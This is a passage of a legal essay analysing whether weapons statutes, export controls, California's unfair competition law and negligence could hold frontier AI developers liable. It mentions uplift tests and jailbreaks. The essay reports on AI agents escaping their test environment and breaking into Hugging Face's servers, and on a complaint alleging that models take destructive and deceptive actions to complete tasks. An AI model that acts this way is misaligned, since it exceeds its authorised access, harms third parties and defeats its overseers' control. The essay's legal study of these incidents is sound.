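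| 18 U.S.C. § 229 | Chemical weapons | Making, possessing or using them; assisting anyone to do so | Knowledge | A model isn't a chemical weapon. Its help fits the broad ban on assistance, but knowledge is missing. |
| 18 U.S.C. § 842(p) | Explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction | Teaching people to make or use them, or distributing information about it | Intent that someone use the information for a violent federal crime, or knowledge that the recipient intends to | A model's answers fit the act well. The mental element is a very poor fit. |
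| 18 U.S.C. § 2339A | Property, services, training and expert advice | Providing them in support of a listed crime | Knowledge or intent that they will support that crime | Access to a model is probably a service, but the developer rarely knows about the crime. |
| California Penal Code §§ 11417 and 11418 | Chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological agents, among others | Possessing, developing, making, transferring or using them without lawful authority | Not spelled out; a court would probably require knowledge | Software isn't on the list. |

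Plaintiffs would have a weak case if they argued that the model itself is the weapon. Under federal law, a biological delivery system is equipment "specifically designed" to spread a biological agent, or a living carrier such as an infected insect. The chemical weapons statute also covers specifically designed devices. A general-purpose model that helps people with tasks like writing emails and fixing spreadsheets wasn't specifically designed to spread biological or chemical agents.

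California's list of weapons of mass destruction is broader in places. It includes industrial chemicals intentionally released as a weapon, and an aircraft or truck used as one. An everyday object can therefore count as a weapon of mass destruction, but the list doesn't include computers. Section 11418 also punishes anyone who uses genetic engineering or "any other biological advance" to create a more dangerous pathogen for one of the section's crimes. A criminal who used an AI model to do this might break that rule, but the model's developer wouldn't unless it shared the criminal's purpose.

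Assistance is a much more promising theory. Section 229 forbids a person to "assist or induce, in any way" someone else's chemical weapons offense, and detailed help from a chatbot could easily qualify. Section 175's ban on assistance covers only help to a foreign state or an organization. If the help went to a lone attacker, prosecutors would have to use the general federal law on aiding and abetting.

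Of the five sections, 842(p) best describes what a chatbot does, because it covers distributing information "by any means." Whether the Constitution protects such information as speech is a separate question. Section 2339A is the most useful for cases involving cyberattacks, because its list of crimes includes some deliberate attacks on computers, such as those that threaten public safety or damage ten or more machines within a year.

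Even section 2339A fits the attack on Hugging Face badly. A person violates it by supporting one of the crimes it lists, and the computer crimes on that list require that someone intended the damage. If no person directed the agents, it is hard to say whose crime OpenAI supported. The weapons statutes therefore fit a model that helps a human attacker better than one that attacks on its own.

The federal government can enforce some of these laws without a criminal trial. It can ask a court for an injunction against preparations for a biological or chemical weapons offense. For a chemical weapons offense, it can also seek a civil penalty by proving its case to the ordinary civil standard. A state or nonprofit has no such right and would have to rely on borrowing.

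Borrowing a criminal statute for a civil suit might not make it broader, though. American courts usually resolve real doubt about the meaning of a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. In *Leocal v. Ashcroft* (2004), a deportation case, the US Supreme Court said that this rule applies even in civil cases, because a criminal statute must have the same meaning in civil and criminal cases.

### *Bond v. United States*

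The US Supreme Court has refused to read the chemical weapons statute as broadly as its words allow. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered a child with her closest friend. Over several months, she spread irritant chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times. The friend noticed the chemicals and avoided them almost every time, but once she burned her thumb slightly and rinsed it with water.

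Federal prosecutors charged Bond under section 229, and she received a six-year prison sentence. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices voted to overturn her conviction, although the statute seemed to cover her. It defines a toxic chemical as one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm, and she had no peaceful purpose.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, reasoned partly that nobody would normally describe what Bond did as using a chemical weapon. He also relied on the division of power between the federal government and the states. Congress passed the statute to carry out an international treaty on chemical warfare, while states have always punished local assaults. Roberts would not assume that Congress had created "a massive federal anti-poisoning regime" without a much clearer statement. The other three justices thought the statute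 did cover Bond, but that Congress had no power to apply it to her.

Developers can use *Bond* against any claim that a model is itself a weapon. If a toxic chemical on a doorknob is not a chemical weapon, it would be hard to argue that a chatbot is one. Developers could also argue that a literal reading of "assist, in any way" would cover chemistry teachers and search engines, just as the government's reading in *Bond* would have covered anyone who misused a household cleaner.

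*Bond* is less helpful to developers when a model has contributed to a serious attack. The court described the statute's central concerns as war, assassination and terrorism, so a plot to poison a crowd falls well within it. The court's concern about turning a local dispute into a federal case wouldn't apply to someone who knowingly helped with such a plot. A stronger defense would be that the developer didn't knowingly help.

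### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish a lot of evidence about dangerous capabilities in system cards, the reports that accompany new models and describe their tests and risks. Some of those tests measure uplift, meaning how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model than without it.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards than before, because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. In one trial, volunteers wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic didn't conclude that the model had definitely crossed its danger threshold.

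OpenAI took a similar position two months later, when it launched an agent within ChatGPT. It treated the agent as having "high" biological and chemical capability under its Preparedness Framework, but said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Someone with a written plan would also still need materials, equipment and practical skill to make a working weapon, and a written test can't measure practical skill well.

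Developers have become less tentative about saying that their models can hack. In February 2026 OpenAI treated a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as its first with high cyber capability, although again as a precaution. In April Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Anthropic gave selected organizations access to the model so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. Three months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

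A plaintiff therefore has much better evidence that current models can attack computers than that they can help a beginner make a working biological weapon, but the weapons statutes mostly cover biological, chemical and similar weapons.

### Whether a warning shows knowledge

If a developer's system card reports that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer can't then claim it was unaware of the danger. But being aware of a danger is different from knowing about a crime.

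Under the Model Penal Code, a template that many American legislatures have drawn on, a person knowingly causes a result if they are practically certain that it will happen. A person who consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk is reckless, which is less serious. A developer that says "We cannot rule out that this model would help an attacker" is describing a risk. If it then released the model without safeguards, a jury might well consider the developer reckless, but none of the five statutes in the table plainly punishes recklessness.

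The California Attorney General's complaint has the same limitation. It alleges that OpenAI is "well aware" that its models act unpredictably and can take destructive and deceptive actions to finish their tasks. That allegation helps with an unfairness or nuisance claim, but under a weapons statute the state would need evidence that OpenAI knew of an actual weapon or plot.

Anthropic has come unusually close to predicting that its safeguards will fail. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (June 2026) that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for its Fable 5 model, but that somebody would probably find one eventually. A universal jailbreak is a method of getting past a model's safeguards that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Fable had already reached hundreds of millions of people when Anthropic wrote this.

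A plaintiff could argue from those numbers that Anthropic must know that at least one user will get past its safeguards and do harm. But under section 842(p), a developer that doesn't itself intend the violence must know that the particular person receiving the information does. Courts in related areas are also wary of treating general knowledge as enough. In 2025 the US Supreme Court rejected Mexico's suit against American gunmakers partly because selling to dealers while knowing that some would supply criminals didn't amount to aiding those crimes. In California, *People v. Beeman* (1984) requires an accomplice to know the criminal's purpose and intend to help.

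The result changes if the developer learns about a particular user. Anthropic says it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days and monitors use so that it can detect and stop successful attacks. Suppose this monitoring finds a conversation in which a user describes a plan to poison people, an employee reads it, and the company leaves the account open. The company then knows about a particular person with a particular purpose, which it could not have learned from a system card.

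Under this rule, a developer that monitors its users closely is more likely to acquire guilty knowledge than one that does not monitor them. Willful blindness covers a company that deliberately avoids looking, but not one that thinks monitoring is too expensive. The safest course for a company that does monitor is to close the account and call the police.

### Export controls

Unlike the criminal weapons statutes, export controls let the government restrict a technology because of what foreigners might do with it, without proving that anyone has committed a crime. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system for "dual-use" goods, software and technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A company that exports without a required license can face a civil penalty even for an honest mistake, but a criminal conviction requires a willful violation.

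Export rules also define knowledge more broadly than the criminal statutes do. Some apply only if the exporter knows that its product will help make biological or chemical weapons, but knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that something is true or will happen. A developer's warning could therefore matter more under these rules, though a test of what a model can do still wouldn't show that a particular export will probably help make a weapon.

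#### The rule on model weights

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, its last month in office. The rule would have controlled exports of advanced chips and some model weights, which are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a private copy of the model without the developer's safeguards. The rule covered the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, but it exempted models whose weights the developer had published.

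The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it only on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which notes that nobody had ever enforced it. The new controls apply to chips, data centers that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, and advanced chip manufacturing, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That seems to leave no general American export rule that names model weights.

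A plaintiff therefore can't argue that a developer broke a rule on model weights by releasing a dangerous model. Even the old rule wouldn't have helped a plaintiff suing over an ordinary chatbot, because the weights stay on the developer's servers when customers use it.

#### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The government did restrict two models for a time. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, its most powerful models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it turned both models off for everyone.

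The dispute was about hacking. A company, reportedly Amazon, had told officials about a way around Fable's safeguards. Sacks said the government acted as a last resort because Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had exposed only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

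According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license because its product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. So the order did not rest on the criminal weapons statutes or on the export rules about biological and chemical weapons.

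US officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn. That worry is reasonable for a model that can find unknown flaws in software, and Mayer Brown thinks public evidence gives it some support. It is much harder to see how a regulation about particular countries justifies a ban that also covers, for example, a Canadian accountant. Mayer Brown calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented.

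It is also unclear whether letting foreigners use a model counts as exporting it. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export if they don't receive the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

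Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a similar argument about foreigners inside the United States. The regulations apply to them only when technology or source code is "released" to them. A Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or code. The government might reply that users can train a rival model on those answers (distillation). The essay compares this to reconstructing source code from a finished program, which is also possible but laborious. The regulations don't treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a release of its source code.

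To get around the problem, Rozenshtein suggests that an answer that helped someone build controlled hacking equipment might itself be controlled technology, because the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. This is probably the best argument for applying export law to a model's dangerous answers, and it would apply to weapons equipment too. But it only supports controlling those particular answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably block such answers.

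On June 18 two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick for his evidence. They also asked whether his department had done the consultation and given the public notice that the 2018 act requires for new controls on emerging technology (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Five days later Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

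Fortune (2026) reported that the government let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26, and that Anthropic announced four days later that access to Fable was being restored. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

The episode shows that federal officials can restrict a model much faster than any court case could, without first proving that the model has helped anyone commit a crime. But it gives other plaintiffs little they can use in their own lawsuits. Anthropic obeyed the order, so there was no obvious violation, and the government then relaxed the order.

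Export law also has a large gap, because it generally doesn't cover software that its maker has published for anyone to obtain. A developer that posts its weights online for free might not need a license, even though one that keeps its weights secret and filters every answer might. Some models are most dangerous when published this way, because people who download the weights can remove the safeguards and no one can take the copies back.

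### An invented case

Suppose a developer asks volunteers with no scientific training to write plans for making a chemical weapon, and experts grade the plans. Volunteers who use only the internet average 25 points out of 100, and those who also use the developer's new chatbot average 60. The developer publishes this result, adds filters that block nearly all dangerous requests in its tests, and releases the chatbot.

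Eight months later, a man who has never contacted the developer opens several accounts and claims to be a chemistry student. He gets past the filters and obtains enough help to make a toxic chemical, which he releases in an office building, injuring 30 people. The California Attorney General sues the developer under the UCL, alleging that it violated the weapons statutes.

The man has almost certainly violated section 229, and *Bond* wouldn't help him, because he attacked a crowd with something that anyone would call a chemical weapon. The developer assisted him in the everyday sense, but not knowingly, as section 229 requires, because it didn't know that he existed or what he was planning. Claims under sections 842(p) and 2339A fail for the same reason. Section 175 applies only if the chemical was a toxin from a living thing. Penal Code section 11418 doesn't apply because the developer never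 possessed the chemical or gave it to anyone.

The state's case still fails with the developer's test result, because the result doesn't show that the company knew about this man. It shows only that the company knew its model could help somebody like him, which is a strong fact in a negligence suit.

Now suppose that two weeks before the attack the man told the chatbot he wanted to kill his former coworkers. The company's software flagged the message and a safety employee read it, but the account stayed open and the chatbot kept answering. Liability under sections 229, 842(p) and 2339A becomes a serious possibility, because what employees learn at work usually counts as the company's knowledge. The developer would probably say that the employee took the message for fiction or an angry joke. If the employee really believed that, the company still lacked the required knowledge. But if the employee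 had emailed a manager "I think this man means it", that defense would be very hard to sustain.

Suppose instead that the man lived abroad, and that the Commerce Department had ordered the company to get a license before letting foreigners use the model. If using a model counts as an export, the company broke export law by giving him access without a license, regardless of what he used the model for or what the company knew about his plans. This is the only version in which the company's state of mind hardly matters to civil liability.

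In the last version, the company never learns about the man, but its executives cancel the filters to beat a rival's launch date. Most people would blame the company far more for this than for the original release. The weapons statutes still don't apply, because the executives were reckless but did not know of any plot. The state would do better to challenge the decision as an unfair practice.

The weapons statutes could still help with that unfairness claim by supplying the legislative policy that California's tethering test requires. A ban on chemical weapons is a very clear policy. The company's best reply is that California has a more specific policy in SB 53, which defines catastrophic risk to include a model giving expert-level help with chemical or biological weapons but doesn't ban such models. That reply would be stronger if the company had followed its own safety framework, which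 it probably didn't do if it cancelled its filters to win a race.

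## The case against using these laws

The lawsuits all ask a court to apply a broad, older law to AI development, a new kind of work. Many critics object even when they agree that a developer was careless, because they think someone other than the courts should make the rules.

The developers hadn't answered the November suits in court by early December, so their public statements are the best guide to their position. OpenAI objects that a lawsuit against one company is a poor way to make rules for all of them. After Florida asked for an injunction, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company wanted policies that apply to "the entire AI industry – not just one company", Reuters reports. Pusateri gave Boone a similar answer about California's suit. Sam Altman had already welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic,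 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

### Fair notice

Constitutional due process prevents the government from punishing a company under a law too vague for the company to know what it forbids. Neither Section 5 nor the UCL mentions models, agents or sandboxes, so a developer can reasonably ask which precaution would have kept it within the law. After an accident, a plaintiff can nearly always name a precaution that would have helped.

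Critics of the FTC's data security cases have made this complaint for years. Gus Hurwitz argued in *Data Security and the FTC's UnCommon Law* (2016) that the agency's many settlements are a poor substitute for court decisions, because a company that settles never learns whether a judge would have agreed with the FTC. Developers can also cite *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), in which the US Supreme Court set aside rulings against two broadcasters because the Federal Communications Commission had tightened its policy on fleeting swear words and nudity after the programs aired.

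Developers could add that plaintiffs are making contradictory demands. Huamani reports that in September, paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. The subscribers say this violates antitrust law and makes their subscriptions less valuable. Two months later, the nonprofits sued most of the same companies for not stopping. But antitrust law restricts agreements between rivals, and a company can keep its own monitoring software on without such an agreement.

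The usual reply to the fair notice argument is that business law has always relied on broad words. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said that economic rules can be less precise than others, partly because businesses can be expected to consult the law before they act. Congress and California's legislators chose words like "unfair" because nobody could list every bad practice in advance. The Third Circuit took a similar view in *Wyndham* when it rejected the hotel company's fair notice argument.

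The fair notice argument hardly applies to deception claims, because a company knows what it has told the public and can check whether it is true. The argument is most persuasive against a penalty for an unfair practice that had never caused trouble before. OpenAI could plausibly make that argument about its agents' first escape in May, but it would be harder to make about the attack in July, which followed weeks of warning signs.

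Notice also matters less when a state seeks an injunction, because an injunction applies to future conduct. By the time a judge issues one, the company has had months to read the state's objections.

### Whether judges should decide

A second objection is that judges are poorly equipped to weigh the benefits and dangers of a whole technology. They see only the evidence the parties present, and they can't commission research, hold public hearings or revise a rule every six months as the models improve.

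Under California's doctrine of judicial abstention, a court may decline to decide a UCL claim if it would have to do an administrative agency's job or settle complex economic policy. It may also decline if an order would be too burdensome to supervise and there is a better way to fix the problem.

The leading example is *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007). The plaintiff accused nursing homes of providing less than the 3.2 hours of nursing per patient per day that state law required. To enforce the rule, a judge would have had to work out which facilities it covered, decide whose hours counted and then keep checking that the homes complied. A state health agency already had the power and expertise to do this, so the California Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of the case.

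A developer might argue that if counting nurses' hours was too much for a court, judging the safety of a frontier model certainly is. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October want an order that would stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Reuters. Researchers don't agree on how to test for that, so a judge would have to choose among their methods.

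California has also lost a similar case. In 2006 the state sued six carmakers, claiming that their cars' contribution to global warming was a public nuisance. A federal judge dismissed the suit the next year in *California v. General Motors*, reasoning that it would require a policy decision about emissions that belonged to the elected branches. The ruling relied on limits that bind federal courts but not state courts, though a state judge might share the concern.

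*Alvarado* has an important weakness as a precedent for AI cases, though. The court could leave nursing homes to an agency that inspected them, but no California agency licenses or inspects frontier models, so a court that abstained would leave the problem to nobody. In *Shuts v. Covenant Holdco* (2012), another panel of the Court of Appeal let a suit over nursing home staffing go ahead because legislators had given residents a right to sue. The attorney general can make a similar argument, because the legislature authorized that office to bring UCL cases.

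Courts also regularly deal with complicated technology. New Mexico won a $567 million public nuisance order against Meta in August 2026, on top of a $375 million jury penalty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*.

Abstention is a much greater danger to the nonprofits' suit than to California's, because the nonprofits are asking the court to decide a much larger question. A judge can decide whether a company's monitoring was running on a particular day, or compare the price of one precaution with the damage it would probably have prevented, without forming an opinion on the future of AI. But the nonprofits want a judge to stop five companies from building new models. To do that fairly, the judge would have to consider everything those models might contribute to medicine, science and the economy, as well as the chance that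 they would cause a disaster.

The nonprofits answer in their complaint, quoted by Reuters, that no other industry gets to regulate itself while developing such dangerous products. That is hard to dispute as a criticism of Congress, but it could also lead a judge to conclude that it is up to Congress to act.

### The duties legislators have already chosen

Developers can also argue that California's elected officials have already debated how careful a frontier developer must be. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The next year he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on transparency. On this view, a judge who used the UCL to impose a general duty of care would be reviving the bill Newsom vetoed.

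The argument has some support in *Cel-Tech*, which held that courts may not override the legislature if it has "considered a situation and concluded no action should lie." But a safe harbor requires clear permission. If SB 53 stated that developers may test agents without supervision as long as the test machines have no internet connection, a developer that followed that rule would be protected even if a judge thought the rule foolish, but SB 53 contains no such permission.

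In vetoing SB 1047, Newsom objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. Someone can hold that view without thinking careless testing should be legal. The veto also left existing laws, including the UCL, unchanged.

The FTC might have more trouble with this kind of argument than California would. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the US Supreme Court required a federal agency to show clear authorization from Congress before claiming power over a question of great economic and political importance. If the FTC used the word "unfair" to decide who may train a frontier model, developers would surely cite that case. A suit over one company's false claim or one badly guarded test would be much safer, since the FTC has brought cases like that for decades. The Supreme Court's rule doesn't limit state officials enforcing state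 law.

### Federal policy and federal law

Even if California law allows a suit, federal law might block it. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. Congress can preempt state law explicitly, or regulate a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state law. A state law is also preempted if a company can't obey both it and federal law, or if it obstructs Congress's goals.

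The policy argument for federal control of AI is serious. Frontier models are sold across the country and have military uses. If a San Francisco judge stopped OpenAI from training a model, customers in Texas, who don't vote for California's attorney general, would lose it too. At a Senate hearing in September, several Republicans stressed that the United States must not fall behind China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But a federal policy displaces state law only if Congress, or an agency using power Congress gave it, has made that policy law.

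#### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump's order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, calls for a light national standard to replace fifty states' varied rules. It directs the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from states that have them.

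The order doesn't cancel any state law. A president can direct federal agencies but can't repeal a California statute, so the Justice Department would have to sue. The order is also aimed mainly at laws written for AI, such as SB 53, while the UCL applies equally to banks and supermarkets. The order's proposal for a bill to preempt state AI laws excludes child safety laws, so the order would be awkward to cite against Florida's claims about children.

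#### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed a pledge called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies promised to:

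- adopt robust internal controls
- have an independent outside auditor check whether the controls work
- set up a committee of the board to review what the auditors find

The accord is a voluntary promise, not a statute or regulation. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text says that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. A developer therefore can't use it to show that federal law permits what a state forbids.

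The accord might even help plaintiffs. According to Roll Call, it states that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely and in a way that builds public trust. A company that advertised that it had joined the accord but never hired an auditor would risk a deception claim.

A better argument for developers is that the federal government has deliberately left companies free to choose their own precautions. A similar argument worked in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). A driver sued because her 1987 car had no airbag, but a federal regulation had let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint so that they could introduce airbags gradually. The US Supreme Court blocked her claim because it would have defeated that plan. Two years later, in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine*, the Court let a family sue over a boat engine without a propeller guard, even though the Coast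 Guard had studied such guards and decided not to require them. AI developers are much closer to the position of the engine maker, which could rely only on a decision not to regulate, than to that of Honda, which had a binding regulation.

#### A Senate draft that would preempt state laws

That could change if Congress acts. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would create a duty of care for AI developers and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Federal courts would be involved if the government tried to block a model, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate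 known major risks* (Rozen, 2026).

A draft doesn't preempt state law, and in mid-November the Associated Press reported that Congress had stopped short of regulating AI. If a bill did pass, the UCL's survival would depend on the bill's wording. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that states couldn't use their general consumer laws against misleading airfare advertisements, because Congress had displaced state laws "relating to" airline rates, routes and services. But in *Altria Group v. Good* (2008), the Court let smokers sue under Maine's consumer law over "light" cigarettes, because the federal cigarette statute preempted rules "based on smoking and health" and the duty not to deceive people wasn't such a rule.

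A bill that displaced "state laws regulating AI models" might leave deception claims alone but endanger an unfairness claim about testing, while one that covered every state law "relating to" AI safety could bar both kinds of claim.

#### OpenAI's federal argument in Florida

One count of Florida's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI violated state consumer law by collecting data from children under 13 without the parental notice and consent that a federal children's privacy rule requires. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July, arguing that this count depended on federal law. The judge sent the case back, but that decision settled only which court would hear it. OpenAI could still argue in state court that federal law preempts the count.

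The federal privacy statute has a preemption clause that bars states from imposing inconsistent liability. But a federal appeals court held in *Jones v. Google* (2023) that a state claim isn't inconsistent if it targets conduct the federal statute also forbids. That decision doesn't bind Florida's courts, but its reasoning would favor the state.

### What the proposals for new liability imply

Several members of Congress want to make it easier to hold developers liable. On September 29, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, announced a bill to make developers liable for designing AI agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly. It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking can apply to both, Roll Call reports. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, then introduced the bill, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions,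 lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). A House Democrat circulated a draft to help injured people sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Defense lawyers can argue that senators wouldn't propose a liability bill if developers were already liable. But legislators propose laws to raise penalties, remove doubt or help different plaintiffs, as well as to fill gaps. The Supreme Court has long warned that a later Congress's views are a hazardous guide to what an earlier one meant. It did rely on later tobacco laws in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), when it held that the Food and Drug Administration couldn't regulate cigarettes, but Congress had passed those laws, not just considered them.

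The Third Circuit rejected a closely related argument in *Wyndham*. The hotel company argued that if the FTC already had power over data security, Congress would have had no reason to pass several specific data security laws, and the FTC would have had no reason to ask for more authority. The court saw no contradiction, because the specific laws did things that the more general FTC Act didn't.

Hawley's bill also seems to address a real but fairly narrow gap. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that state tort law and the FTC's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could already provide accountability in civil courts. He said criminal hacking laws may be harder to use because legislators wrote their intent requirements for human offenders. A recklessness standard would reduce that difficulty, since prosecutors wouldn't have to show that anyone at the company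 knew an agent would break into a particular server. The bill is therefore decent evidence that criminal law falls short, but not much evidence about whether the UCL does.

Trump has taken the opposite view from Hawley. On September 14 he said the government already had enough power to regulate and prosecute technology companies, which suggested he wouldn't sign a bill with new rules for AI, according to 凤凰网科技's *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report. He presumably meant federal power, not California's. Still, it would be awkward for the administration to say that existing laws are enough and then object whenever someone tries to use them.

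### Negligence, contract or regulation instead

Some critics accept that careless developers should pay for harm but think negligence law is a better tool. A negligence plaintiff must show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and caused an actual injury. The court then awards compensation that matches the loss. This keeps judges away from sweeping questions about AI. It also sends the money to the victim, whereas a private plaintiff can't recover damages under the UCL.

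Contract law is even narrower. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, so Hugging Face might sue for breach of contract, without proving carelessness, if its account terms prohibited unauthorized access. But someone whose data was on the servers usually has no contract with OpenAI.

Negligence law can also leave such people without compensation. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses near Los Angeles lost customers when a huge gas leak drove residents away. The California Supreme Court held that they couldn't recover in negligence for purely financial losses, since the leak hadn't injured anyone at the businesses or damaged their property. The same rule could bar a claim by a company that had to close its website for three days because of a rogue AI agent. A public case under the UCL can go ahead without anyone proving such losses.

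Developers also contest negligence claims. OpenAI is defending several suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It also says that ChatGPT isn't a product, which would rule out ordinary product liability, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Those arguments may be right in the shooting cases, but a company that makes them can't very convincingly tell a judge in a UCL case to leave everything to negligence law.

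Steven Shavell argues in his classic law and economics article *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that lawsuits work better than regulation when companies understand their own risks better than officials do. Lawsuits also cost less to run, because courts act only after something goes wrong. But regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, or when victims might never identify who hurt them.

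Frontier AI developers know far more about their models than any official does, which favors lawsuits. But no company, and perhaps no insurer, could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people. It can also be hard to trace the culprit, as Hugging Face found after the July break-in.

Law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that when a developer causes a small, compensable harm in a way that could easily have caused a disaster, courts should add punitive damages for the larger risk. That would give developers a reason to prevent disasters they could never pay for. But courts would have to estimate how likely the disaster was, which is the same problem that makes unfairness claims about catastrophes so difficult.

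On the largest risks, the critics who favor regulation have the better argument, because a regulator can demand precautions from every developer before anyone is hurt. But Congress hasn't created such a regulator, and California's main AI safety statute leaves most of the precautions to the companies. Regulation and lawsuits can also coexist. Drug companies need federal approval for their products and still face consumer protection suits when they mislead people about those products.

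## Who may sue, and for harm that has not happened

Before a court decides whether a developer broke the law, it must decide whether the plaintiff has standing to sue, meaning a sufficient stake in the dispute, usually an injury of its own. Standing causes little trouble in an ordinary lawsuit, because the injured person is the one suing. It is a serious obstacle in AI safety cases because the worst harm that plaintiffs fear hasn't happened and, if it did, would fall on everyone. In Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, lawyers urged caution about suits to prevent such a disaster. Whether a plaintiff has standing depends largely on who is suing and in which court.

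### Public prosecutors

Public prosecutors have the easiest route. When they sue for the public under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), they don't have to show that they or anyone else lost money. The statute also lets a court stop a business that "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, so prosecutors don't have to wait for harm to occur.

Future harm still matters, but as part of the claim. A state that calls a company's testing a public nuisance has to prove that the testing really threatens the public, just as the FTC has to prove that an unfair practice is at least likely to injure consumers. The California Attorney General has an advantage here because the complaint starts from an attack that has already happened.

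A government's freedom to sue varies by court. In 2025 the Trump administration sued Hawaii in federal court to stop the state from suing oil companies over climate change. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the court ruled that the United States lacked standing because its concerns were "abstract" and depended on what other people might do. A state that sues to enforce its own consumer law has a much stronger claim to standing, since it has an obvious interest in people obeying that law.

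Prosecutors also choose which cases to bring, and none has asked a court to halt frontier development across the whole industry. A group that wants such an order has to bring its own suit and meet the rules for private plaintiffs.

### Private plaintiffs after Proposition 64

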